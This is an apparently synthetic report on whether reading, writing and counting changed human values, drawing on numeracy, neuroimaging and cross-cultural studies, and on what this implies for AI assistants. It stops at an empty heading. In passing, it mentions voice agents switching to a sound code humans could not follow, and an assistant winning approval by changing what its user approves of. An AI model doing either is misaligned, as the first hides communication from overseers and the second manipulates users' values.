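# What reading, writing and counting did to human values, and what this implies for AI assistance

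## Tools for thinking, and what would count as a change in values

Reading, writing and counting are inventions. People lived without them for most of human history, and everyone who has them today learned them from somebody else. Psychologists and anthropologists know much about how these skills change memory, perception and reasoning. They know much less about whether the skills also changed what people care about, including what they count as fair, whom they feel they owe something, and which ways of living they respect. This matters now because many people write, calculate and decide with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), and developers generally want AI systems to serve human values. If a tool for thinking can change values, an AI system may change the values its developers want it to serve.

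### Learned tools

A *cognitive technology* is an invented, learned tool for thinking, such as a script, a written ledger or a count list (the memorised series "one, two, three" and so on). The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks points out in *Understanding numbers as cognitive technology* that some technology exists only in the mind, and a count list is a good example.

Much of the case for calling number words a technology comes from the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people of the Brazilian Amazon. In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett and colleagues showed Pirahã speakers a set of spools of thread, added or removed one spool at a time, and asked how many there were. As the set grew from one to ten, speakers used the word *hói* only for a single spool. When it shrank from ten, they used it for as many as six. The word therefore seems to mean something like "few", and the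 language appears to have no word even for "one". The researchers also asked fourteen adults to put out as many balloons as there were spools. With the spools lined up in view, participants got 54 of 56 trials right. When an experimenter first hid the line behind a folder, they got 24 of 56 right, and their errors grew with the size of the set.

So the Pirahã understood that one balloon too many spoils a match. They lacked a way to keep track of an exact quantity across time or space, which number words provide. Frank and colleagues caution that a person can match seven spools by putting one balloon beside each, without having the quantity seven in mind. Researchers still debate how much exact numerical thought depends on number words. MIT has reported that among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, most people match sets correctly only up to the highest number they can count to.

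Frank (2012), in *Cross-cultural differences in representations and routines for exact number*, adds that to work with exact quantities, a person needs a set of symbols (spoken numerals, notches on a stick, an imagined abacus) and a routine for using them, such as counting or column addition. Both have to be available at the moment of use. In the experiments on colour and navigation that Frank and colleagues cite, participants lose the advantage that words give when they are busy with another verbal task. A change in values should persist through such a distraction.

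Writing moves the symbols out of the head. In *Engineering the Minds of the Future*, the philosopher Michael Madary (2021) takes the written word as the standard example of a cognitive technology. He borrows Edmund Husserl's point that mathematics would not have got far if each mathematician had needed to re-prove every earlier result before building on it. Madary also recalls an old complaint from Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which an Egyptian king turns down the gift of writing because people who rely on it will stop exercising their memories. Both Husserl's point and Plato's complaint are about how writing affects people's abilities.

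People pass these tools on by teaching. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2018) notes that writing is only five to six thousand years old, too recent for genetic evolution to have produced brain mechanisms specialised for reading. Each child builds those mechanisms through demonstration, instruction and correction by other people. This argument is hardly disputed for reading, but Heyes also extends it to language and imitation, where it is contested. Madary describes the long-run result using the psychologist Michael Tomasello's metaphor of a ratchet. People copy an innovation faithfully enough to keep it, then modify it, and the next generation starts from the modified version.

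*Augmentation* is the use of a tool that lets a person remember, reason, write or decide beyond their unaided ability. If a Pirahã speaker learned to count and then passed the hidden-spools test, that would be augmentation, but it would not show any change in what the person wanted.

### Values and changes in them

A *value* here is something a person treats as worth pursuing or respecting for its own sake. This excludes skills, factual beliefs and mere means to something else. Psychologists use a similar notion. In *Understanding value change*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2022) quotes Shalom Schwartz's influential definition of values as beliefs about desirable ends or conduct that hold across situations, guide choices and are ranked by importance. Schwartz thinks people everywhere share the same ten basic values, so only their order can change. Sociologists more often treat values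 as shared cultural resources, which would allow a society to acquire new ones.

Observing what a community does is not enough to establish what its members value. Van de Poel describes what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but everyone follows it because each believes the others approve of it. Surveys in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso find low support for female genital cutting although the practice is widespread. A tool that only let people discover each other's opinions could therefore transform a custom without changing anyone's mind about whether it was good.

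*Value change* means any lasting change in a person's or a society's values, whether good, bad or neutral. The term leaves open whether morality itself ever changes. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) likewise study changes in what people take to be good and right, without judging whether moral truth also changes. *Value drift* is value change that nobody chose or reflected on, and in this report it refers to such change as a side effect of using a tool. Someone who learns to read scripture in order to become more devout, and does so, has not undergone value drift, because they chose that change.

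These definitions depend on a distinction between means and ends, which the American philosopher John Dewey doubted was sharp. He thought every end is provisional and serves some further end, as van de Poel and Kudina (2022) explain in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*. They therefore treat values as devices for evaluation that people carry over from earlier experience and partly share. Dewey was probably right that "for its own sake" is a matter of degree, but the distinction is still useful because one can ask whether a person would go on caring about something after it stopped serving the purpose that first led them to value it.

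The last term, *alignment target*, comes from AI research and means whatever the developers of an AI system intend it to serve or obey. This may be people's preferences, values or instructions, or principles they reach by a fair procedure. Value change matters here because a target based on people's preferences or values changes with them.

### Four ways a tool can alter a choice

Suppose a villager lends seed grain to her neighbours every spring and gets it back, more or less, after the harvest. For years she has kept track in her head. Then she learns to write and records each loan in a book, and her dealings become stricter and more exact. Several quite different things could explain this, though an outsider might well conclude that writing has changed her values.

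She may have learned a fact. She thought a cousin had paid up two years ago, but she finds in the book that he still owes three sacks, so she asks for them. She has wanted loans repaid since before she could write. A neighbour with a good memory could have had the same effect by mentioning the three sacks.

Or the book has made an old aim achievable, and the result looks like new ambition. She always wanted to lend to the families across the river, but could not keep track of more than a dozen debts. Now she can manage fifty, and she becomes the largest lender in the valley.

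Or the book may have made a different rule easy to apply. Suppose her household and two others lend 24 sacks from a common store, and after a hailstorm the borrowers can return only 12. Custom would give each household four. From the book, she can see that the households contributed 12, 8 and 4 sacks, so repaying half of each contribution gives them 6, 4 and 2. She adopts the proportional split because it takes a minute to work out and ends the argument, and she need not think it fairer. If rain ruined the book, she would go back to four sacks each without feeling that she had wronged anyone.

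Finally, her values may have changed, so that exact repayment, once a way of keeping the store full, now matters to her in itself. When a neighbour brings a goat worth more than his debt, at no agreed date, she feels slighted. In a quarrel over water, where nobody has written anything down, she argues that equal shares cheat the household that gave most.

Only this last case is value change in the strict sense. The test is whether the villager, before she could write, would have made the new choices if she had been given the facts, reach and ease of calculation that she later got from the book. If so, her old values explain those choices and only her circumstances differ. If she would still have split the grain evenly and welcomed the goat, then she later came to want something she had not wanted before. Nobody can run this test on a real village, so researchers have to approximate it, for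 instance by looking at choices where the tool gives no help. An increase in strictness or in proportional sharing is not enough by itself to show that values changed.

Danaher and Sætra give a longer list of six mechanisms by which technology changes moral beliefs and practices. Technology adds options, makes some choices easier or harder, makes new relationships possible, changes what people in a relationship expect of each other, shifts the balance of power between them, and changes how they perceive a situation. Their list classifies changes in the world around a person, while the four ways classify what has happened to the person's reasons. The list is useful because it also draws attention to the borrowers. A lender with written proof has more power than one without, and the neighbours who borrow from her may start to pay on time only because they can no longer dispute the sum. Danaher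 and Sætra would count this change in practice as moral change, but it need not involve a change in anybody's values.

The contraceptive pill shows how hard it is to tell whether a technology changed people's values or only their circumstances. Danaher and Sætra emphasise that effective contraception cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from upwards of 85% to less than 5%, and that attitudes to sex outside marriage changed as a result. Van de Poel, who looks at the Netherlands, where the pill arrived around 1963, agrees that the risk fell but doubts that this explains enough, since condoms had existed for centuries. Personal values had already begun to shift between generations, and women could take the pill for reasons unconnected with casual sex, which made it less taboo. On this account, the pill mostly let people act on values that they, or younger people around them, already held.

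People can, however, come to care about a rule they follow for convenience. *Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), begins with a couple who wore step counters on a long European holiday. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's total. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps were more important than friends or music. He describes the general pattern in an interview quoted in *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. A person with rich or still-developing values enters a setting, such as a technology or an institution, that offers a simple and usually numerical version of those values, and "the simplified version takes over". *Value Capture* argues that this happens because a crisp measure has an advantage both in private reasoning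 and when people must justify themselves to others. The villager's proportional split has that advantage, because she can defend 6, 4 and 2 by pointing at the page, whereas to defend four each she would have to explain at length what neighbours owe each other. The holiday story is an anecdote, so it shows that the process is conceivable but not that it is common.

The route may be easier still across generations. Van de Poel reports the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's view that people form their values mainly before adulthood, so societies change their values largely as one generation replaces another. Van de Poel also cites studies which find that migration, education or a financial crisis can shift values later in life. Madary cites experiments in which children take the first way they see someone use a tool to be the correct way, and become indignant when another person uses it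 differently. Those experiments did not concern accounts or debts, but the villager's daughter, who has never watched anyone divide grain without the book, could easily come to regard the proportional split as simply what is fair. She would then do out of conviction what her mother did to save time, which would be value drift that no one had chosen at any point.

### Whether AI belongs in the same series

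Comparing AI with writing makes sense only if the two are alike in the relevant respects. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case that they are, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. Large models are the systems behind chatbots and image generators, which developers train on enormous collections of text and pictures. People have long learned from others' experience through cultural technologies such as writing and print, and coordinated through social ones such as markets and bureaucracies. Many of these technologies compress information. A price sums up conditions of production that no buyer could survey, but leaves out most of the detail. Farrell and colleagues argue that a large model compresses written and pictured culture in a similar way, and also lets people recombine it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing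 indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

Farrell and colleagues contrast cultural technologies with agents, which perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it and set themselves new goals. Humans create new beliefs and values by doing these things, and cultural technologies then transmit and organise them. If that is right, an AI model would influence values mainly through what it keeps and loses when it compresses its training data. Farrell and colleagues note that large models are most accurate about whatever is common in that data, which could make cultures more alike, although designers could also use the models to bring out variety. Print, markets and bureaucracies helped to transform whole societies, so Farrell and colleagues think that grouping AI with them raises its potential impact, and they do not mean the comparison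 to reassure.

The contrary view is that AI systems are agents, or are fast becoming agents, and that the history of tools is the wrong guide to them. Farrell and colleagues call this view of large models "fundamentally misconceived", while granting that nothing in principle rules out an artificial agent. They judged in March 2025 that existing systems were very far from human capacities, and later progress challenges that judgment more than any other part of their article. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, agree that number words, writing and notation are technologies, but they describe language models as having joined the community of speakers that maintains a language. They open with a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents switched from English to a modem-like sound code that no human listener could follow, after each had confirmed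 that the other was an AI. A count list cannot take part in a conversation as these systems did, but taking part in a language is less than having goals of one's own, so the example does not establish that AI systems are agents.

A system can consist of compressed human culture and still act towards a goal. The history of writing and counting is then good evidence about the compression but poor evidence about the goal. With a ledger, the villager decides what to look up and what to do about it. An AI assistant could, in a single conversation, report what the cousin owes, draft the demand, suggest the proportional split and explain why it is fair. If developers reward a system for winning her approval, it might succeed by changing what she approves of. Researchers have studied this possibility with formal models, and it does not arise with a ledger.

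Did reading, writing and counting change what people value, as well as what they know and can do? Does that history tell us anything about people who now think with AI? If AI systems do change their users' values, should the systems' alignment targets allow for those changes?

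## Brain imaging: what learning to read changes, and what it cannot show about values

Brain scans give the most direct evidence that a learned tool changes a person physically. Writing is too recent for the brain to have evolved for it, so people read with brain tissue that evolved for other work. In 2007 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen built on this fact to propose *neuronal recycling*, the hypothesis that a cultural invention must fit into existing brain circuits. *A cultural side effect* quotes their condition that these circuits be "sufficiently close to the required function and sufficiently plastic" to redirect much of their capacity to the new use.

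For reading, the niche is in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, where neighbouring patches respond most to faces, places, tools or bodies. In literate adults, whatever their script, a small patch on the left, called the visual word form area, also responds strongly to written words. The hypothesis explains why this patch is in the same place in nearly everyone, since older wiring would limit which parts of the cortex can take on reading. It also predicts that, because cortex is limited, learning to read should weaken whatever the patch did before. Most of the argument has been about whether it weakens face recognition.

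### Adults who learned to read late

Most early imaging studies compared people who had gone to school with people who had not, so they could not separate the effects of reading from those of everything else schools do. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, separated the two by including late readers, who had never attended school but had learned to read as adults. They scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults: 10 who were illiterate, 22 late readers and 31 who had gone to school as children. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracked blood oxygen, a sign of neural activity, while participants looked at letter strings and pictures and listened to speech.

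The better a person read, the more strongly the word form area responded to letters. Reading performance accounted for almost half of the variation in that response. The relation also held among people who had never been to school, so learning as an adult is enough to produce it. In a region that handles speech sounds, the response to spoken sentences was about twice as strong in readers as in illiterate participants. When participants judged whether a string of sounds they heard was a real word, the word form area became active in readers but not in illiterate participants, apparently because readers call up the spelling.

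These effects therefore appear even when people are not reading, and a change in values would have to do so too. But groups that differ in literacy also differ in other ways. Some responses to faces and houses were stronger in better readers, but this difference was between mainly urban and mainly rural participants, regardless of their schooling. Dehaene and colleagues suspected that it came from familiarity with such sights rather than from literacy.

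Teaching people to read gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, recruited 51 illiterate Hindi speakers from two villages near Lucknow in northern India and assigned them alternately to lessons or no lessons. For six months, a professional teacher taught the lesson group to read and write Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. On average, these learners went from knowing about 10 of the 46 primary characters to 34, and from reading fewer than one of 86 test words to seven, so most were still beginners.

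Skeide and colleagues scanned participants at rest, with their eyes closed. After the lessons, activity in the visual cortex rose and fell more closely in step with activity in deeper structures that help direct eye movements and attention. The untaught group showed no such change. People whose brains changed more also tended to have learned more, with correlations of about 0.4.

The study is weaker than its design suggests, because only 30 of the 51 people entered the analysis. Eighteen did not complete the scans and three moved too much in the scanner. That left 21 of the 28 people who had lessons but only 9 of the 23 who did not. Those who did not finish were younger and did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning than those who did. After these losses, the original assignment no longer ensures that the two groups were alike. The comparison group also had no teaching, so, as Skeide and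 colleagues acknowledge, practice with any set of intricate symbols might have had the same effect.

*Changed functional connectivity at rest in functional illiterates after extensive literacy training* (Mohammadi, Münte and colleagues, 2020) also found changes in resting brain activity. The participants were 20 German adults who read poorly despite years of school and who took a seven-month literacy course. The course included cooking together, fitness training and cultural events, so if the participants' values had changed, nobody could have said whether reading was responsible.

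### The disputed cost to face recognition

The claim that reading competes with face processing in the brain comes from the 2010 study. At the site of the word form area, illiterate adults responded more strongly to faces than literate adults of similar social background did. Across all 63 participants, however, the decline in this response with better reading was not statistically significant. At the spot where each person's brain responded most strongly to faces, better readers' responses were no weaker. The difference appeared only some distance from that spot, and it was most marked in people who had learned to read as children. Dehaene and colleagues called the competition modest and left it to later research to test whether good readers are worse at recognising faces.

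Averaging over many brains can make two separate patches look like one shared patch. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, therefore followed individual children. They scanned ten French six-year-olds six times, from the end of kindergarten to the end of the first school year. Eight returned for a seventh scan a year later. In the scanner, the children watched for the cartoon character Waldo among pictures of words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies.

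The researchers found no word form area before school began. It appeared within two to four months of the start of lessons, clearly in eight of the ten children. In the earlier scans, the same spots had responded modestly to tools and hardly at all to faces, and they kept their response to tools after they began responding to words. The patches that responded to faces did not shrink or move. The children's memory for faces improved over the two years, in line with their time at school rather than their reading speed.

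Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues revised the recycling hypothesis accordingly. In the new version, reading takes over tissue that is not yet firmly specialised. In people who never learn to read, responses to faces and tools gradually spread into this tissue. Reading prevents that spread, and face responses grow mainly on the right side of the brain instead. This would reconcile the 2018 findings in children with the 2010 findings in adults, because the difference would take years to emerge. But a study of ten children, picked partly because they could lie still, cannot confirm what happens by adulthood.

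Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, dispute any such loss in adults. They scanned people in northern India who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate. Better readers showed stronger early visual responses to pictures in general, and no kind of picture produced a weaker response. Their responses to text and to faces were also more alike. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain* (2019) reports that over ninety people took part and that the areas for faces, houses and tools did not differ in location or size.

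The two teams disagree about whether literate adults respond less to faces at this site. The Indian sample is larger, and the key 2010 comparison included only ten illiterate people, so a substantial loss now looks unlikely, though a slight shift at the edge of a patch would be easy to miss. What matters in everyday life is how well people recognise what they see, and *Does neuronal recycling result in destructive competition?* tests this directly. Among 97 literate, low-literate and illiterate people from the same socioeconomic background, those who read better also recognised objects better, even after adjustment for cognitive ability and familiarity with tests.

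Reading may still displace something else. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which some patches of cortex that had responded to limbs came to respond to words during elementary school. According to the review *The reading brain*, people keep the original functions of the word form area when they learn to read, but where those functions go is an open question.

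### Mirror images

A different side effect of reading has better support. The visual system at first treats mirror images as equivalent, which helps people recognize a goat whether it faces left or right. But in the Latin alphabet, *b* and *d* differ only in the direction they face, so children have to stop treating mirror images as the same, at least for letters. *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal*, a review, suggests that literacy may be partly responsible for the word form area lying on one side of the brain, and for readers' ability to tell words and letters from their mirror images.

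The new distinction extends beyond letters. *A cultural side effect* reports that learning to read interferes with recognising the identity of familiar objects. Readers find it harder to ignore the direction of a cup's handle when judging whether two pictures show the same cup. Pegado, Comerlato and colleagues used electrical recordings in *Timing the impact of literacy on visual processing* and found that illiterate adults and late readers differ in their early visual responses, so reading seems to affect seeing itself as well as later judgment. The effects may still be narrow. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*, an editorial, describes a large study of children learning to read English in which reading made no difference to scores on general tests of visual skill. The editorial suggests that reading may alter only the visual habits that interfere with it.

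Of these findings, the one about mirror images most resembles value drift. People who learn to read become more sensitive to which way a cup is facing. They don't choose this by-product, and it persists when no text is present. The change affects what readers notice and makes them slower to match a cup with its mirror image, but it doesn't give them new desires.

### From a changed region to a changed aim

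These studies measured brain responses, reading, memory and recognition, but none measured values. Even if values depend on the brain, showing that reading reorganises the brain does not show that it probably changes values. All learning changes the brain, including learning the way to a new shop, so the same reasoning would make every lesson a probable cause of value change. The changes that the scans found were mostly in areas for vision and speech, where one would expect learning to read to have an effect.

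A better attempt would look at regions involved in motivation. In *Learning to read Chinese promotes two cortico-subcortical pathways*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested and scanned 334 Beijing schoolchildren twice, about a year apart. Children who read better at the start tended to have a stronger connection a year later between the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and a stronger connection at the start also predicted better reading a year later. The striatum takes part in learning from reward, but this doesn't show that reading changed what the children found rewarding. Inferring a mental change from the brain region involved is called reverse inference, and it fails when the region has several functions. Wang and colleagues link the same connection to attention, memory and reasoning. To find out whether the children's aims had changed, someone would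 have to ask them or watch what they chose, and the scan would not be needed for that.

The villager with the grain ledger and her neighbour might have word form areas that look the same on any scan, although she uses her ledger to collect every debt and he uses his to remember whose debts he has forgiven. Her daughter, who sincerely believes that shares should follow contributions, might have a similar scan too. So similar scans are no evidence that two people share the same values.

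Adding a questionnaire about values to the 2010 study would not have shown whether learning to read changed people's values. Adults who never went to school and later learn to read have often made an effort to do so, and they may have cared about different things beforehand. The scans do show that a learned tool can still change the adult brain, within six months in Skeide and colleagues' study. That is a reason not to assume that only children are affected. It is compatible with Inglehart's view that values form early, because the visual system could stay adaptable long after a person's values have settled.

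### Writing essays with ChatGPT

The best-known brain study of AI use is easy to misread in the same way. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) used electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG) while 54 people wrote short essays. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 had no tools. According to the technology news site The Decoder, most participants were students at five Boston-area universities, and they had 20 minutes for each essay, on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test.

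Each person wrote three essays, all under the same condition. The researchers estimated how closely the signals from different parts of the brain were linked. These links were strongest in people who wrote unaided, weaker in those who used a search engine and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

Eighteen of the 54 participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker links in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as under-engagement. They call the long-term effect "cognitive debt", meaning that saving effort now leaves a person less able or less ready to think unaided later.

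The claim about lasting effects depends on this fourth session, in which some of the 18 participants switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided and the others did the reverse. The former ChatGPT users were writing without help for the first time in the experiment, whereas the unaided group had already practised for three sessions, so some of the difference could come from practice. In the first three sessions, the ChatGPT group was measured while using the tool, and any tool that does part of the work should reduce brain activity during use, just as a calculator reduces mental arithmetic. In a published comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue that the results allow a more conservative interpretation.

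Later work has mostly cited the experiment without repeating it. In September 2026, *PAUSE*, a paper on a self-reflection tool for AI users, still described it as a preprint. In November, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) again reported the result from the 18 people in the last session. *PAUSE* also describes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. This analysis supports the worry about learning much better than 18 EEG recordings do, but it measures study habits and memory, not values.

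The answers about ownership come closest to being about values, but they are still weak evidence of a change in values. A student who let ChatGPT write most of an essay and says it does not feel like hers may be right, and she may still care a great deal about doing her own work. Evidence of a change would be that, after months of using the assistant, she no longer thought it mattered who had written an essay, even when she had no assistant available.

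### A design that could detect a change in values

Yeatman and colleagues have already run most of the experiment needed. They randomly assigned five-year-olds who could not yet read to one of two summer courses, each with 30 hours of small-group teaching over two weeks. One taught letters and their sounds, and the other taught vocabulary, grammar and listening comprehension without text. Both had the same timetable and amount of play. Before and after the courses, the researchers recorded the magnetic fields from brain activity while the children looked at words, faces and cars.

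Only the letter group improved at naming letters and sounding out simple strings. Visual responses changed differently in the two groups, though not as the recycling hypothesis predicted. The response to words mainly fell in the language group and barely rose in the letter group. Children whose response to words grew did not respond less to faces or cars. Because both groups had teachers, classmates and lessons, the difference between them came from what they were taught. Skeide and colleagues could not draw that conclusion because their comparison group was untaught.

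A study of values would also measure participants' values before the reading course, after it, and again some months later. Illiterate adults would be suitable participants, and the comparison group could have its reading lessons afterwards, so that nobody lost the chance to learn. The measures should be spoken tasks in which reading gives no advantage, such as dividing a payment between two workers or judging a neighbour who breaks a promise. The interviewer should not know who has had which lessons, whereas in Skeide and colleagues' study all the investigators knew. The comparison group should also hear the reading group's texts aloud. Otherwise, if stories about thrift in the primer made people thriftier, the change would look like an effect of literacy.

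The same plan would work for an AI assistant. Researchers would assign access at random, and participants would do the value tasks without the assistant. Scans before and after would show whether the people whose brains changed most also changed most in their values. The scans would be the least necessary part of the study, because a trial without them could answer the question about values almost as well and include many more participants.

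## Fieldwork: does literacy or schooling change how people reason?

In 1931 and 1932, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria made two expeditions to villages and herders' camps in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where he gave people reasoning problems and argued with them about their answers. Their replies became the most famous evidence that literacy and schooling change thought. They also bear on values, because they show what people regarded as good reasoning. Some told Luria that his way of sorting things was stupid, or that it was wrong to speak about what one had not seen.

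### Luria's expeditions

Luria and his colleague Lev Vygotsky believed that how people reason develops from how they live and work. Central Asia looked like a good place to test this because the Soviet government was collectivising farms, opening village schools and drawing women into public life. In *Cultural Differences in Thinking*, Luria describes comparing five groups. Two of them, illiterate women in remote villages and illiterate peasants who farmed on their own, had little contact with these changes. The other three were women on short courses for kindergarten teachers, collective-farm activists who had spent a little time at school, and women who had entered a teachers' school after two or three years of study.

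The interviews took place in tea houses or around a campfire, usually with several people listening and joining in. The researchers introduced their problems gradually, like riddles, while an assistant took notes nearby. They then challenged each answer, often by saying that another man had answered differently.

Researchers showed Rakmat, an illiterate peasant of thirty, drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet, and wanted him to group the three tools and leave out the log. He insisted that all four belonged together, because a saw and a hatchet are no use without wood. When they told him that another man had chosen only the tools, he guessed that the man already had plenty of firewood. They then showed him three wheels and a pair of pliers. He agreed that no single word covered both, but still kept them together because you might need the pliers to tighten something in the wheels.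 So Rakmat could see the researchers' distinction but thought it was beside the point. People with only a year or two of schooling sorted by category without prompting.

Luria also used syllogisms, in which two statements together imply a third. In the best known, the researchers said that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. They then asked what colour the bears there were. A villager of 37 replied that there were different sorts of bears. When the researchers repeated the problem, he said that he had seen a black bear and no others, and that "we don't talk about what we haven't seen". He said he would believe an old man who had seen a white bear and told people about it. A young Uzbek who was listening then volunteered that, going by the researcher's words, the bears must be white.

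A second syllogism was about cotton, a crop these villagers knew well. The researchers said that cotton grows only where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton can grow in England. The same man said he did not know, because he had never been beyond the Kashgar country. When pressed, he said cotton would not grow there if it was cold, but would if the soil was loose and good. Others in the most isolated groups gave the expected answer only after the researchers asked them to go by the words alone.

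Luria concluded that these people reasoned very well about matters of direct concern to them but had not learned to use syllogisms to reach new conclusions. He thought they distrusted premises that did not come from their own experience and did not treat such premises as universal, so they took the parts of a syllogism as separate statements. Some could not repeat a syllogism accurately. When asked to recall that precious metals do not rust and that gold is a precious metal, one person turned both statements into questions. The educated groups drew the right conclusions at once. Luria took this as proof that social change, and formal schooling above all, can reorganise people's thinking within a few years.

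His comparison cannot show which change made the young Uzbek ready to go by the words. The activists differed from the isolated peasants in literacy and schooling, but they had also planned harvests, distributed work and argued in meetings.

### Doubts about the method

The American psychologist Michael Cole edited the English translation of Luria's *Cognitive Development*, the full account of the expeditions. In his foreword, he says that Luria presented the findings as evidence of the benefits of collectivisation, but that a Soviet critic pointed out in 1934 that they could also be read as an insult to the peasants. The book did not come out in the Soviet Union until 1974. Cole reports that Luria regarded the work as an extended pilot project that nobody could repeat. Luria saw new ways of thinking in the results, but Cole suspected that people had begun to apply ways of thinking they already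 had to the unfamiliar situation of an experiment.

Historians of psychology have been harsher. *Do illiterates have illusions?* (Arunkumar, van Paridon and colleagues, 2021) summarises work by Russian scholars who found Luria's account short on methodological detail and not entirely accurate. Luria had made up his own tests, and he and Vygotsky were committed to the idea that socialism would produce a new kind of person. He reported that educated people saw optical illusions far more often than illiterate people did. He telegraphed to Vygotsky that "the Uzbekis have no illusions", which the secret police apparently took as a comment on Soviet rule.

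Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether literacy affects how people see visual illusions, using 161 people in Chennai, India, who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate. In one of the illusions, the Müller-Lyer, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Participants had to say whether the lines were the same length. Someone who sees the illusion will say no, but someone who is distracted by the laptop and guesses will say yes about half the time, and so seem partly immune to the illusion. To distinguish guessing from immunity, the researchers also showed control pictures, such as the same lines without arrowheads. In the first experiment, people who read poorly made more mistakes overall, including on the control pictures. Across both experiments, the researchers found no support for the idea that literacy affects whether people see illusions.

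This result undermines Luria's most surprising claim and gives good reason to distrust his percentages. It does not affect his findings on syllogisms, where other researchers have repeatedly met the same refusals. In Liberia, the psychologist Sylvia Scribner asked people a question quoted in *Does The Hedgehog Climb Trees?* (1998): if everyone who owns a house pays house tax, and Boima does not pay house tax, does he own a house? The premises imply that he does not, but a person reasoning from experience will consider what they know about Boima, or about who really pays the tax. Scribner found that unschooled adults tended to reason from experience and schooled adults from the premises. It remained unclear whether schooled adults did so because they could read or because they had been to school.

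### A script learned outside school

Most research before the 1970s could not separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling, because nearly everyone who could read had learned at school. The Vai of north-western Liberia were an exception. They had used their own writing system, in which each character stands for a syllable, for about 150 years, and taught it to one another without schools or professional teachers. Between a fifth and a quarter of Vai men could read and write it. Scribner and Cole (1978) explain in *Literacy without Schooling* that learning the script did not require mastering any large body of knowledge that a man could not have picked up in conversation. They could therefore compare men who had learned to read without going to school with men who had neither learned to read nor gone to school.

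They began by giving more than 700 Vai adults questionnaires and tests, including the kinds of sorting and verbal reasoning tasks on which earlier researchers had based their claims about literacy. In Senegal, for example, the psychologist Patricia Greenfield had found that schoolchildren switched more readily from sorting by colour to sorting by shape or function, and explained their choices better. She suggested that written language frees thought from its immediate context. Among the Vai, people with more schooling did better on the tests, but men who could read only Vai did no better on the sorting and reasoning tasks than men who could not read at all.

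Next, Scribner and Cole tested a narrower idea, that learning to write makes people better at analysing language. They asked participants to define words, explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence and reason from syllogisms. Those who knew the script did slightly better on some of these tasks, such as explaining grammatical mistakes. But doing well on one task hardly predicted doing well on another, so the researchers found no sign of a general ability.

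After a year the researchers changed their approach and looked at what people used the script for. Men who knew it wrote and received between one and forty letters a month. They also kept business accounts and listed the gifts that guests brought to funerals, which the family had to return later. In a letter from 1964, one man asks a relative for the last forty of the 160 dollars he owed the men who had sawn his timber. Such letters follow a fixed form, in which the writer first says what kind of message is coming. A farmer explained that only then will the reader pay attention.

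Scribner and Cole therefore taught people a simple board game, took the board away and asked them to explain the game to someone who had never seen it. They also had participants dictate a letter explaining the game to someone far away. Men who knew the script gave much more information than men who did not, both in the letter and face to face. Nearly all the men who knew the script began by saying what sort of game it was, much as a Vai letter would.

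A second test drew on what makes Vai hard to read. The script leaves no spaces between words and does not mark tone, which can change a word's meaning, so readers try out strings of syllables aloud until they make sense. Advanced readers of Vai understood recorded sentences better than anyone else when the sentences were broken up into syllables, but knowing the script gave no advantage when they were broken up into whole words.

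These benefits extended beyond reading and writing, but not far. Scribner and Cole concluded that literacy is a set of practices, each of which trains the skills it uses. They allowed that a society with many more uses for writing might see broader effects, and they called their own evidence "skimpy". The men had also chosen to learn the script, so some differences may have existed beforehand. The negative result is harder to dismiss, because more than 700 people took the tests and some of the same tests did show differences by schooling. If the same holds for AI assistants, it would be a mistake to treat "using AI" as having a single effect, since drafting letters with an assistant could affect people quite differently from checking sums with one.

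The funeral lists are the closest thing in this research to the grain lender's ledger. A family that writes down every gift could become stricter about returning exactly what it received. The researchers tested reasoning and communication, so nobody knows whether this happened.

The Vai results show that literacy alone is not enough to produce the style of reasoning that Luria found in educated people, but they cannot show that schooling without literacy would produce it. The review *Reasoning Across Cultures* notes that testing this would require a school that doesn't teach reading, which is unlikely to exist.

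### What the schools taught

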